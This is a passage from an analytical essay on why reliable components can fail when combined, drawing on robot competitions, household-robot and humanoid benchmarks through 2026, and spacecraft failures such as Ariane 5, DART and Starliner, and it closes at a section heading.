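Much of this account comes from people who competed. The teams answered voluntarily, and Atkeson and colleagues wanted, among other things, to settle a dispute with Tartan Rescue over whether moving slowly had prevented falls. They argue that, of the teams that attempted every task, only theirs and Tartan Rescue would have been useful in a real disaster, because the others needed people to rescue their robots. That standard is reasonable, but it favours their own team, which never completed the course. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, studied the operators using task attempts, times and critical incidents. They also found that the division of work between person and robot mattered, which supports at least the competitors' emphasis on operators.

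Two runs per team are far too few to estimate reliability. One success in two attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The Atlas teams had also received their electric forearms only months earlier, so their failures may have come more from the new hardware than from the difficulty of combining skills.

Human control is the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about autonomous robots. Operators usually found the door handle, valve or drill in the camera image and marked it, and the robot then planned its movements and kept its balance. Most teams gave the robot a single plan for each task. No robot could have followed an instruction such as "turn valve 204" by itself. Removing the operators would have removed their errors, but most robots would then have been unable to find the objects they needed. The 7% rate therefore almost certainly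 overstates what the robots could have done alone.

### Humanoids in 2026

Robots can now do some jobs without an operator. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in the right container. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

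In the trial, the robot had to find the right part, pick it up and keep its place in the sequence while working in a real factory. One model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. But the job did not involve doors, stairs or rubble, and the factory was far more predictable than a disaster site.

As 凤凰网 notes, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. The meaning of 96% also depends on what counts as one success. If it is a single bracket, a set of ten would be complete only 66% of the time, assuming independent errors. If it is a full set, a robot preparing 500 sets in a day would still leave about 20 for someone to fix. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. A forecaster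 would most like to see that comparison, but Cardenas sells the robot and gave no figures.

The success rate of DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo humanoid picked up objects from a shelf 76% of the time, from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Someone who saw only the unscrewing would greatly overestimate the robot's chance of replacing a bulb.

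Language models can also control humanoids, though the broadest test so far was in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, for ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

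GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

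This test is harder than the 2015 finals because no person marks the target or rescues the robot. It is easier in other ways, since each episode starts fresh, so an error in one can't affect the next, and a simulated forearm can break only if the simulation is programmed to include breakage.

The software between the model and the robot also affects the result. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that researchers had already trained to move the robot. A language model's score therefore depends partly on the controller and the connection between them, so a forecaster can't assume it applies to a robot with a different controller.

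Progress has recently been fast. The evaluation company Playground tracks five robot benchmarks. According to its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts grew from 17% to 25% over one year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that if this pace continues, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and two new language models account for much of the gain. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

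Sceptical forecasts can be as wrong as extrapolations from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots learned to do both from video demonstrations without it. His forecast was wrong because he counted force sensing as a necessary skill, whereas the kitchen robot in Wang's experiment failed because the list of parts left out a skill it needed.

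### How much of the 2015 course is routine now

Humanoid robots routinely walk across a clear floor, at least in simulation, and going through doors is getting close to routine. IHMC's current humanoid does it automatically, and the one Hu and colleagues tested usually got through a half-open door in simulation. A robot that can fit a part onto a cart should also be able to operate a valve or a switch, but that is an inference from a different task.

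Using the power tool looks harder. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded with a dustpan 32% of the time, and a drill is heavier and pushes back. None of the 2026 tests described here include rubble, stairs or getting out of a car, so we can't tell from them whether a humanoid could handle these without an operator. By the product rule, a robot that did each of the eight tasks unaided 90% of the time would complete the course in 43% of runs. That assumes moving between tasks adds no new failures, which the 2015 finals give good reason to doubt.

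## Picking and placing objects in warehouses and homes

To move an object, a robot has to find it, get within reach, grasp it, carry it and release it in the right place. This is a much shorter job than the disaster course, and robots were doing it without an operator by 2015. Researchers have published success rates for the separate stages and for the whole job, which show where robots tend to fail.

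### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon held a contest for warehouse robots each year from 2015 to 2017. In the first, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed products from a shelf and put them in a container, with no human help. A correct pick earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how many other products shared the bin, plus up to three for an awkward product. Teams lost points for dropping or damaging a product or removing the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

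*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 26 teams together picked 36 correct products out of a possible 312, or 12%. The winning team, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten and scored 148 points. MIT came second with seven products and 88 points, and the third team picked three. Half the teams scored nothing, even though they had subsystems that Correll and colleagues call impressive.

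One team looked very promising in the warm-ups but then picked only one product. Its planner had chosen a path that turned the gripper and wound the vacuum hose around the arm. The planner did not adequately account for the hose, and no earlier test had produced that movement. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the hall's overhead lights.

Correll and colleagues surveyed the teams afterwards, and 21 of the 25 that replied agreed that perception needs to be better integrated with motion planning. Expertise in one component didn't seem to help much. Groups known for computer vision did worse than the top three teams, all of which said they lacked a background in it. But there were so few successful picks that this is only an impression.

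*Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge* (Eppner, Höfer and colleagues) reports that the Berlin team later ran its unmodified robot twice on each of the contest's five shelf layouts. The robot picked the right product in 85 of 120 attempts, or 71%, and averaged 118 points. Its winning score in the contest was about a quarter higher. A winning score will often overstate a robot's usual performance, because a lucky run is more likely to win.

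Nearly half of the robot's 35 failures involved two products. It failed in all eight attempts with a large box that it had to tilt to get out of the bin, and in nine of its ten attempts with a small packet of spark plugs. If the robot had an independent 71% chance of success with each product, it would have a 1.6% chance of completing a 12-product order. But for any order that included the box, the chance was close to zero, however well the robot handled everything else.

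### Separate modules or tight coupling

Robot builders usually divide a system into modules, such as perception, planning and control, that they can develop and test separately. Eppner and colleagues accept that this makes a complex system manageable, but argue that a bad division makes the problem harder than it needs to be. Their robot gripped products with a suction cup on a vacuum cleaner nozzle. The cup held on almost wherever it touched a product, so the vision software didn't have to locate products very precisely. Until researchers know which division suits this kind of work, they advise building tightly coupled systems and repeatedly revising the division into modules.

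The next year's winner had a more conventional design. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team used an industrial arm and as many off-the-shelf software components as possible. The robot recognised products almost flawlessly, but it picked only nine of the 12 it was asked for. Most of its difficulties came from the planner, which treated all contact as a collision to avoid and so rejected many grasps in crowded bins. A demonstration of the recognition software would have been a poor guide to how many products the robot could pick.

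An Australian team built Cartman, the 2017 winner, in modules but concentrated on testing the whole system. The team's *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017) describes Cartman as both highly modular and highly integrated, so the two approaches can be combined.

In the 2017 finals, teams' success rates at grasping items were only weakly related to their final scores. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) lists how often each of the eight finalists' robots lifted an item when it tried. The two best rates, 79% and 78%, belonged to the teams that finished fourth and seventh, while Cartman won with 63%. The rank correlation between grasp rate and final score was about 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

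The correlation was low partly because the job also rewarded speed and accuracy. The team with the 78% grasp rate took 59 seconds per attempt, about twice as long as Cartman, and incurred seven penalties while handling 14 items. Many teams also gave up before reaching the hardest items, which would have inflated their grasp rates. Eight teams with one run each are too few to show that the true correlation is low.

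All three winning robots could detect at least some of their failures and try again. In the Berlin robot's control program, 34 of the 50 transitions between states dealt with errors. Cartman weighed each item to check that it had the right one, and used a pressure sensor to tell whether the suction had held. In a test lasting just over seven hours, 241 of Cartman's 863 grasp attempts failed, but people had to correct only ten of those failures and reset the machine once for a skipped drive belt. At least 26 of the 37 stowing and picking tasks in that test must therefore have finished without help, which one could not have predicted from the 72% grasp success rate alone.

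### OK-Robot in ten homes

Warehouse contestants knew at least some of the products in advance. Homes are less predictable, and *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested how well existing models could work in them without retraining. A person filmed the room with an iPhone, and software turned the video into a map of labelled objects. When the user named an object and a destination, the robot found the closest match on the map and drove to it. A grasping model then proposed grips, a second model discarded any that weren't on the named object, and the robot picked the object up, drove to the destination and dropped it.

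The robot completed the job in 58.5% of 171 trials across ten homes. The researchers then tidied each room in two rounds, removing clutter, excluding ambiguous objects and moving others within easier reach. After the second round, the success rate was 82.4%. The table shows where the trials failed. The figures for dropping are approximate because they come from subtracting the other failures from the total.

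| Stage | Trials lost, room as found | Success once reached | Trials lost, tidied room | Success once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reaching the object | 15% | 85% | 4% | 96% |
| Grasping | 25% | 70% | 13% | 86% |
| Dropping | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| Whole job | | 58.5% | | 82.4% |

Multiplying the three rates for a room as found gives the overall 58.5%, apart from rounding, but only because each rate counts only the trials that passed the earlier stages. Testing the product rule would require measuring each module's success rate separately in the same homes. Liu and colleagues instead compared alternative modules in three laboratory environments.

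Their results do show how much the setting matters. Someone who saw the robot only in tidied rooms would overestimate its success rate in ordinary ones by 24 percentage points. Some of that difference comes from choosing easier objects rather than from tidying the rooms.

Several failures arose between modules. The grasping model was not designed for this robot's gripper and sometimes proposed grips that the arm could not reach. The navigation system had to stop the robot within arm's length of an object while leaving room for the gripper to move, whereas many navigation systems only need to bring a robot to where it can see the object. The map search was also sensitive to wording, failing on "grey eye glass box" but succeeding on "grey eyeglass box". Because the software never checked whether a step had worked, any one of these failures ended the job.

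### HomeRobot, with and without perfect vision

*HomeRobot* (2023) set a similar task without the initial filming. The robot had to find a named object in an unfamiliar home, pick it up, find a named piece of furniture and place the object on it. The table shows the share of trials in which a system with learned skills got through each stage. The apartment figures come from 20 trials. In one simulation the robot received perfect labels for everything in view, and in the other it used an object detector called Detic.

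| Stage completed | Real apartment | Simulation, perfect labels | Simulation, Detic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 70% | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picked it up | 45% | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Found the destination | 30% | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Placed the object (whole job) | 20% | 14.8% | 0.4% |

In the apartment, each stage after the first lost about a third of the remaining trials, so no single weak part explains the 20% success rate. The simulations are more informative about prediction because only the vision changed between them. They show that a forecast that multiplies the stages' success rates has to count a shared part's errors in every stage that uses it. If Detic's mistakes had affected only the search for the object, and the other stages had performed as they did with perfect labels, the whole job would have succeeded 4.8% of the time. The actual rate was 0.4%, because every later stage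 also relied on Detic and became less reliable.

The detector also changed which search method was better. With perfect labels, learned navigation found the object in 67% of episodes and a rule-based method in 57%. With Detic, the rates were 22% for the learned method and 29% for the rule-based one, probably because the rule-based method built a map that reduced the effect of the detector's mistakes.

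A contest based on the same task attracted 61 teams in 2023. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry, from UniTeam, succeeded in 10.8% of simulated episodes, compared with 0.8% for the organisers' rule-based system. UniTeam used the same detector as the organisers but adjusted its confidence threshold for each kind of object, improved the robot's movements, and had the robot check its work and go back a step after a failure. Because UniTeam made these changes together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from recovering from failures, but none of it required a better detector.

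The organisers then gave each of the top three teams three runs on a real robot. UniTeam succeeded once. The organisers' own learned system, which had scored 0% in the contest simulation, succeeded twice. Liu and colleagues cite UniTeam's 33% success rate to support their claim that OK-Robot performs nearly 1.8 times as well as earlier work, but one success in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%.

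### One model from camera to movement

One possible remedy for the failures between OK-Robot's modules is to train a single model on everything from camera images to arm movements, which leaves fewer interfaces to get wrong. The model learns to grasp with the gripper it will use. It also receives new camera images as it works, so it may be able to correct for the robot having stopped in a bad position.

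Such systems are called vision-language-action models. *π0.5* (2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, along with recordings of other robots and captioned images from the web. Given camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes the next subtask in words, for example "pick up the plate". A second part of the network then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a short series of movements. In symbols,

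π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *g*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *g*),

where *o* is what the robot observes, *g* the instruction, *s* the subtask and *a* the movements.

The first factor on the right does not contain *g*, so the movements depend on the instruction only through the written subtask. The model therefore still contains one interface, between the part that writes the subtask and the part that moves the arm. If the subtask is "pick up the cup" and there are two cups, the part that moves the arm can't use the original instruction to determine which one the user meant. Training both parts together should make such mismatches rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

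The researchers tested the model in three real homes that were not in its training data. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each. They report consistent success on jobs lasting about two to five minutes. But the score is roughly the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50%. An average of 50% could mean that every trial was half finished, or that half the trials were completed and the rest made no progress. The score can't be compared with OK-Robot's 58.5%, which counts only completed jobs.

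The same researchers trained versions of the model on equal amounts of mobile-robot data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence that joint training can carry over to new homes if the training data covers enough different ones.

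### Long household jobs

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, counts completed jobs. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. They lasted 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry. The two leading entries adapted the π0.5 model. The runner-up improved its system after the contest and then completed 15% of attempts, according to *Openpi Comet* (2025).

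The 2026 contest had 100 tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system, which completed 41.2% of 2,000 attempts. It uses a *world action model*, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. Because the tasks changed between 2025 and 2026, the success rates don't measure progress exactly. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) makes a closer comparison using only the 50 tasks from 2025. On those tasks, one team's score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.260 to 0.371 between the two contests, even though robots had a quarter less time in 2026.

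The higher success rates of 2026 came from systems that reintroduced some separate components. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports 1,000 attempts with each of three versions of its system. A single model completed 27.2% of them, several models 40.6%, and the full system 45.4%. He et al. added separately trained components for picking, placing, opening and closing, a model to estimate progress, and software to choose between components. They didn't measure how much each addition contributed.

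The estimate of progress addresses a problem that short tests of one skill barely reveal. A kitchen can look much the same before a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and after it has put the cup back, so the current image alone may not show whether the robot should take the cup out or move on to the next step. The system also uses images from the previous two seconds, but a job of several minutes requires a longer memory.

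Other teams gave a general-purpose model tools for controlling the robot, which is closer to the modular approach. He and colleagues cite a system using GPT-6 Astra that completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. That sample is too small to show that it did worse than their own system, which completed 41.2%. It was much slower and used many more tokens, taking over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, including preparation.

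*RoboHarness* (2026) gives Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another general-purpose model, similar tools without training it on robot data. The model scored 0.445, with partial credit, on ten of the 2025 tasks. But a person had written a procedure for each task, so the score doesn't measure part of the planning that a household robot would have to do itself. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, a general-purpose model scored 0.639 on 14 tasks, against 0.108 for π0.5. The team had selected those tasks because they were hard for π0.5, which exaggerates the difference.

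### Where the gap goes

None of these tests compared a jointly trained model with a modular system on the same jobs in the same real homes, so the size of any advantage from joint training is unknown. Joint training probably removes some interface failures, such as grips designed for another robot's hand. Most of the remaining failures involve situations the training data doesn't cover, successes the robot doesn't reliably repeat, or mistakes it doesn't notice.

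Coverage is the best documented of these. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24% on kinds of task that were not in its training data. Training on a task did not guarantee success. The model had trained on both closing a jar and putting a ring on a peg, but it closed the jar 87% of the time and never got the ring on the peg. Coverage is much easier to achieve where the range of objects and places is narrow, as with the brackets that Apollo sorted for Mercedes-Benz.

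Reliability also varies by task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a jointly trained model on real robots, with ten runs per task. The model succeeded in 92.5% of runs on short one-armed tasks like those in its training data, and in 72% on tasks that needed two arms. At 92.5%, it would complete four such tasks in a row only 73% of the time if failures were independent. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, π0.5 scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight, so its average score is a poor predictor of its score on any particular task.

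When a job is divided into learned skills, a robot can also finish one skill in a position from which the next doesn't work, as happened with the humanoid that came through the door facing the wrong way. Rui and colleagues found this problem when chaining π0.5 skills, in work cited by He and colleagues.

Joint training makes prediction harder in one respect, because it leaves no separate modules whose success rates a forecaster could multiply. Two new benchmarks partly make up for this. Behavior-Skill starts a simulated robot in the middle of a job and tests a single skill, while ManiUnit also shifts the robot's position and joints to measure how much the skill depends on them. Skill tests that start from positions robots reach during a job should predict success on the whole job better than tests that start from a position the developer chose.

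## Spacecraft built from proven parts

A new spacecraft often gets one attempt, compared with the hundreds a robot can make at a household task, and engineers can only partly reproduce the spacecraft's operating conditions on the ground. They therefore rely on parts that have worked on earlier missions or in separate tests. Official inquiries often reconstruct mission failures step by step, so spacecraft provide unusually detailed evidence of how proven parts can fail when combined.

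### Ariane 5's guidance units

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. About 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the failure to the guidance units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had almost the same design and software as the units on its predecessor, Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

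The software included a routine for aligning the unit before launch. The routine served no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. On those rockets, leaving it running let operators restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

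During flight, the routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted the number from a 64-bit format, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below that limit while the routine was running. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number exceeded it.

The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. But the specification required a guidance unit to shut down its processor after any such error, because engineers were planning for random hardware failures, which a backup unit can cover. The backup gave no protection against this error because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The remaining unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the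 engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so far from its direction of travel that the air tore it apart.

The engineers had looked for variables that could cause this kind of error, found seven, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that each either had a physical limit or was far from causing an error. That was true on Ariane 4 for the variable that failed. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

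Two kinds of test could have caught the problem. The supplier could have put a guidance unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals from Ariane 5's predicted flight. Engineers could also have included the real units in their simulations of the complete flight, which used a lot of real equipment but only software models of the guidance units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. Lions accepts that these arguments were technically valid, but says it was risky to assume that separate tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software with the actual trajectory.

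Ariane 4's record provided almost no evidence about this risk, because an Ariane 4 flight could not push the number over the limit. Each further success usually lowers the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, as with the robot that grasped an object 100 times out of 100. But even a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed nothing about what would happen on a faster trajectory.

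### DART's collision

NASA launched DART, an experimental spacecraft built by Orbital Sciences Corporation, in April 2005. DART had to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for much of a day without help from the ground. It got near the satellite as planned, but less than 11 hours into the mission it hit the satellite, and a few minutes later it ended the mission for lack of fuel. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that DART at least partly met 11 of its 27 objectives, but none of the 14 that involved operating close to the satellite, which was the purpose of the mission.

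Orbital Sciences had carried over many design features from its Pegasus rocket to DART, including software that mostly ran a fixed, timed list of commands. That works for a launch, where events happen in a known order. Close to another spacecraft, DART had to respond to events that its designers had not anticipated, and the software could not adapt.

To navigate, DART repeatedly predicted its position and speed and corrected the prediction using its sensors. In simplified form,

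new estimate = prediction + *k* × (measurement − prediction),

where *k*, the *gain*, sets how far the software trusts the measurement. If the prediction and the measurement differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the readings of the main GPS receiver. But the velocity reading from that receiver was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements until the software restarted again. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission, and the thrusters wasted fuel correcting errors that existed only in the software.

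A simplified example, with invented gains and an invented restart limit, shows why the gain mattered. Suppose the software corrects only its position estimate, once a second, while its velocity estimate stays wrong by 0.6 metres per second. The predicted position drifts by 0.6 metres between corrections, and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the disagreement, where *k* is the gain. The disagreement therefore levels off at 0.6/*k* metres, which is 6 metres with a gain of 0.1 and 60 metres with a gain of 0.01. If the software restarts whenever the disagreement reaches 30 metres, it will restart repeatedly at the lower gain but never at the higher one. DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, and investigators later showed that the original setting would have broken the cycle of restarts.

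The engineers had lowered the gain to improve DART's performance in simulations, but under pressure to launch on time they did not test the change properly with the flight hardware and software. The simulations also missed the velocity problem, because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. The real receiver's error was a known bug that the team had never corrected. Most of the team did not know that the navigation software used the velocity reading, so those testing the receiver saw no need to fix the error or include it in the simulation.

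Part of this problem lay in the navigation software itself rather than in integration. The software was required to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, more than three times the actual error. Testing it alone with wrong velocities could have exposed its weakness.

DART also had a laser sensor for close range. Far from the satellite, the sensor gave only the satellite's direction. It was supposed to start measuring distance too once DART passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the sensor never started measuring distance. DART could aim at the satellite more and more accurately, but had no reliable measure of how far away the satellite was.

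DART was approaching the satellite at 1.5 metres per second when they collided, but its navigation software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The collision avoidance system had switched on 83 seconds earlier, when DART, at that speed, would have been about 125 metres from the satellite. But the system used the same navigation data, so, like Ariane 5's second guidance unit, it shared the fault it was meant to guard against and could not take effective action.

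Ground staff had noticed the high fuel use but could do nothing about it. DART could not receive commands, because its designers thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy. DART also underestimated its remaining fuel and ended its mission with about 30% still in the tank, although NASA concluded that the extra fuel would have extended the mission by only minutes.

SpaceNews reports that the chief investigator, Scott Croomes, said DART's failure had no single cause and that avoiding any one of the contributing errors would have prevented it. The faults were not independent, because poor documentation and hurried testing let several of them through. This made them more likely to occur together than independent faults would be. Four independent faults, each with a one-in-five chance, would coincide in only one mission in 625 on average. A complex spacecraft can also fail through many different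 combinations of faults, so the chance that one of them will occur can be high even when each is very unlikely.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner is a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first flight, in December 2019, it carried no crew and had to reach the station by itself. Starliner was supposed to set its mission clock from its rocket's after the rocket set the correct launch time in the final part of the countdown. NASA explains that a coding error made Starliner do this too early. After separating from the rocket, it followed the wrong part of its schedule, so it used too much fuel and never reached the station.

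The capsule could read a clock and follow a schedule, and the rocket could keep time, but the capsule read the rocket's clock at the wrong moment. Boeing had tested the two together extensively, but not in one continuous simulation of the mission. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so engineers divided the mission into "chunks" and tested each one several times (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*). He said they had considered this adequate and were not taking shortcuts.

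Dividing a mission this way allows more tests of each part, but testers have to supply each segment's starting conditions. If they give the segment after separation the correct time, the clock error can't appear. Tests of a robot's skill have the same problem when they always start from a convenient position. Members of NASA's safety advisory panel thought a full test could have caught the error, and Mulholland accepted in hindsight that Boeing should have run one.

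The wrong clock may have prevented a worse failure. Because of it, Boeing and NASA checked other parts of the software during the flight and found an error in how the capsule would fire its thrusters when it discarded its service module, the section that carries most of them. The error could have made the module hit the capsule. Boeing corrected it in time, and the capsule landed safely.

The final review made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. Such a test was difficult because no single facility could test all the electronics and software together, according to a panel finding quoted by Research & Development World. SciTechDaily describes a rehearsal Boeing later ran, which started 26 hours before the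 simulated launch and continued through docking and landing. Launch controllers took part from Florida, and the rocket's maker helped in Houston after testing Starliner's hardware in its own laboratory.

### Starliner's thrusters

The next failures were in the hardware, which a long software rehearsal could not test. Aerospace America reports that stuck valves stopped a launch in 2021, and that three of the service module's thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, although the capsule reached the station. Starliner made its first crewed flight in June 2024, with two astronauts aboard. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it home without its crew, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days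 in space.

The thrusters had not broken, but the software stopped using them when the pressure in their combustion chambers moved outside set limits. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that heat turned some of the oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel, to vapour before it reached the chambers. A design and manufacturing defect also left the valve seals poorly held in place, so they swelled outwards and restricted the flow, and the heat made this worse. NASA's investigation found that the demand the guidance system's firing commands placed on the thrusters also contributed (SpaceQ, 2026).

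Firing thrusters frequently gives precise control, and it is sensible to stop using a thruster that appears faulty. But frequent firing also produces heat, which can make several thrusters appear faulty at once. A test of one thruster would predict this only if it reproduced both the firing pattern and the temperature inside the finished spacecraft.

The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before Starliner's first flight, in 2019, had shown Boeing and NASA that the thrusters might get hotter than they had been qualified for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed one. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier investigations had often stopped before finding the direct cause, or had accepted a problem as unexplained. An uncrewed flight is about as realistic as an end-to-end test can be, but it helps only if engineers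 find out why a failure happened.

In February 2026 NASA classified the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators named three root causes, all organisational. NASA knew too little about the spacecraft because of its hands-off contract, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and NASA accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. These conclusions rest partly on 66 interviews held after the flight, when knowing the outcome may have affected people's memories. The warning about temperature is stronger evidence because it dates from before the failures.

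The investigation also found a design flaw that no flight had exposed. Starliner's propulsion system was required to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two faults, but it could not. The flaw had existed since early development, and engineers noticed it only while preparing for the 2024 launch.

Boeing has since added heat barriers and parts that carry heat away, and changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F (56°C). NASA plans to try them on an uncrewed flight in January 2027. Controllers will test the thrusters thoroughly during that flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Astronauts are not due to fly on Starliner again until the middle of 2028, eight and a half years after its first flight. Planned launch dates were a poor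 guide to this delay. In 41 of the 60 months before the 2024 flight, a launch was planned within the next six months.

### Two missions that met their aims

In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Remote Agent combined three programs. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, an executive turned the schedule into commands and carried them out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify faults. To test how the three worked together, engineers simulated faults such as a stuck thruster valve.

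On the second day, Remote Agent failed to switch off the probe's engine because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. This could happen only if events occurred in a particular order, which they had never done in ground tests. The programs had worked together on the ground, and only the timing was slightly different in flight. Operators took back control, found the cause and ran a second, shorter experiment a few days later. Together, the two experiments met all of Remote Agent's objectives.

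DARPA's Orbital Express mission launched in March 2007 with a servicing spacecraft and a target satellite joined together. That spring and summer, the servicing craft transferred fuel and a battery to the satellite, and repeatedly separated from it and docked again without a pilot. The servicing craft carried a version of the laser sensor that DART had used, so DART's failure did not mean that the sensor was unsuitable. The two missions differed in the system around the sensor and the order of the tests. Orbital Express engineers started with the two craft attached, then separated them by about ten metres and later by several kilometres.

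Orbital Express had a serious fault too. In May a sensor computer failed while the two craft were separated, and they drifted kilometres apart. Ground controllers took about a week to bring them back together. The same kind of fault on DART would have ended the mission, because nobody could send it a command.

In both Remote Agent and Orbital Express, the assembled system failed, but people had the means and time to recover it. Starliner's 2024 docking also depended on human recovery. When forecasting whether a mission will meet its aims, the ability to recover may matter as much as the chance of a fault. But recovery isn't always possible. Ariane 5 broke up about two seconds after its guidance failed, too quickly for any operator to help. Remote Agent and Orbital Express are also weaker evidence that a system can work unaided than their completed objectives suggest.

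DARPA was already developing Orbital Express when DART launched, so the two years between the missions do not measure how long it took to solve DART's problems.

### How often proven parts fail together

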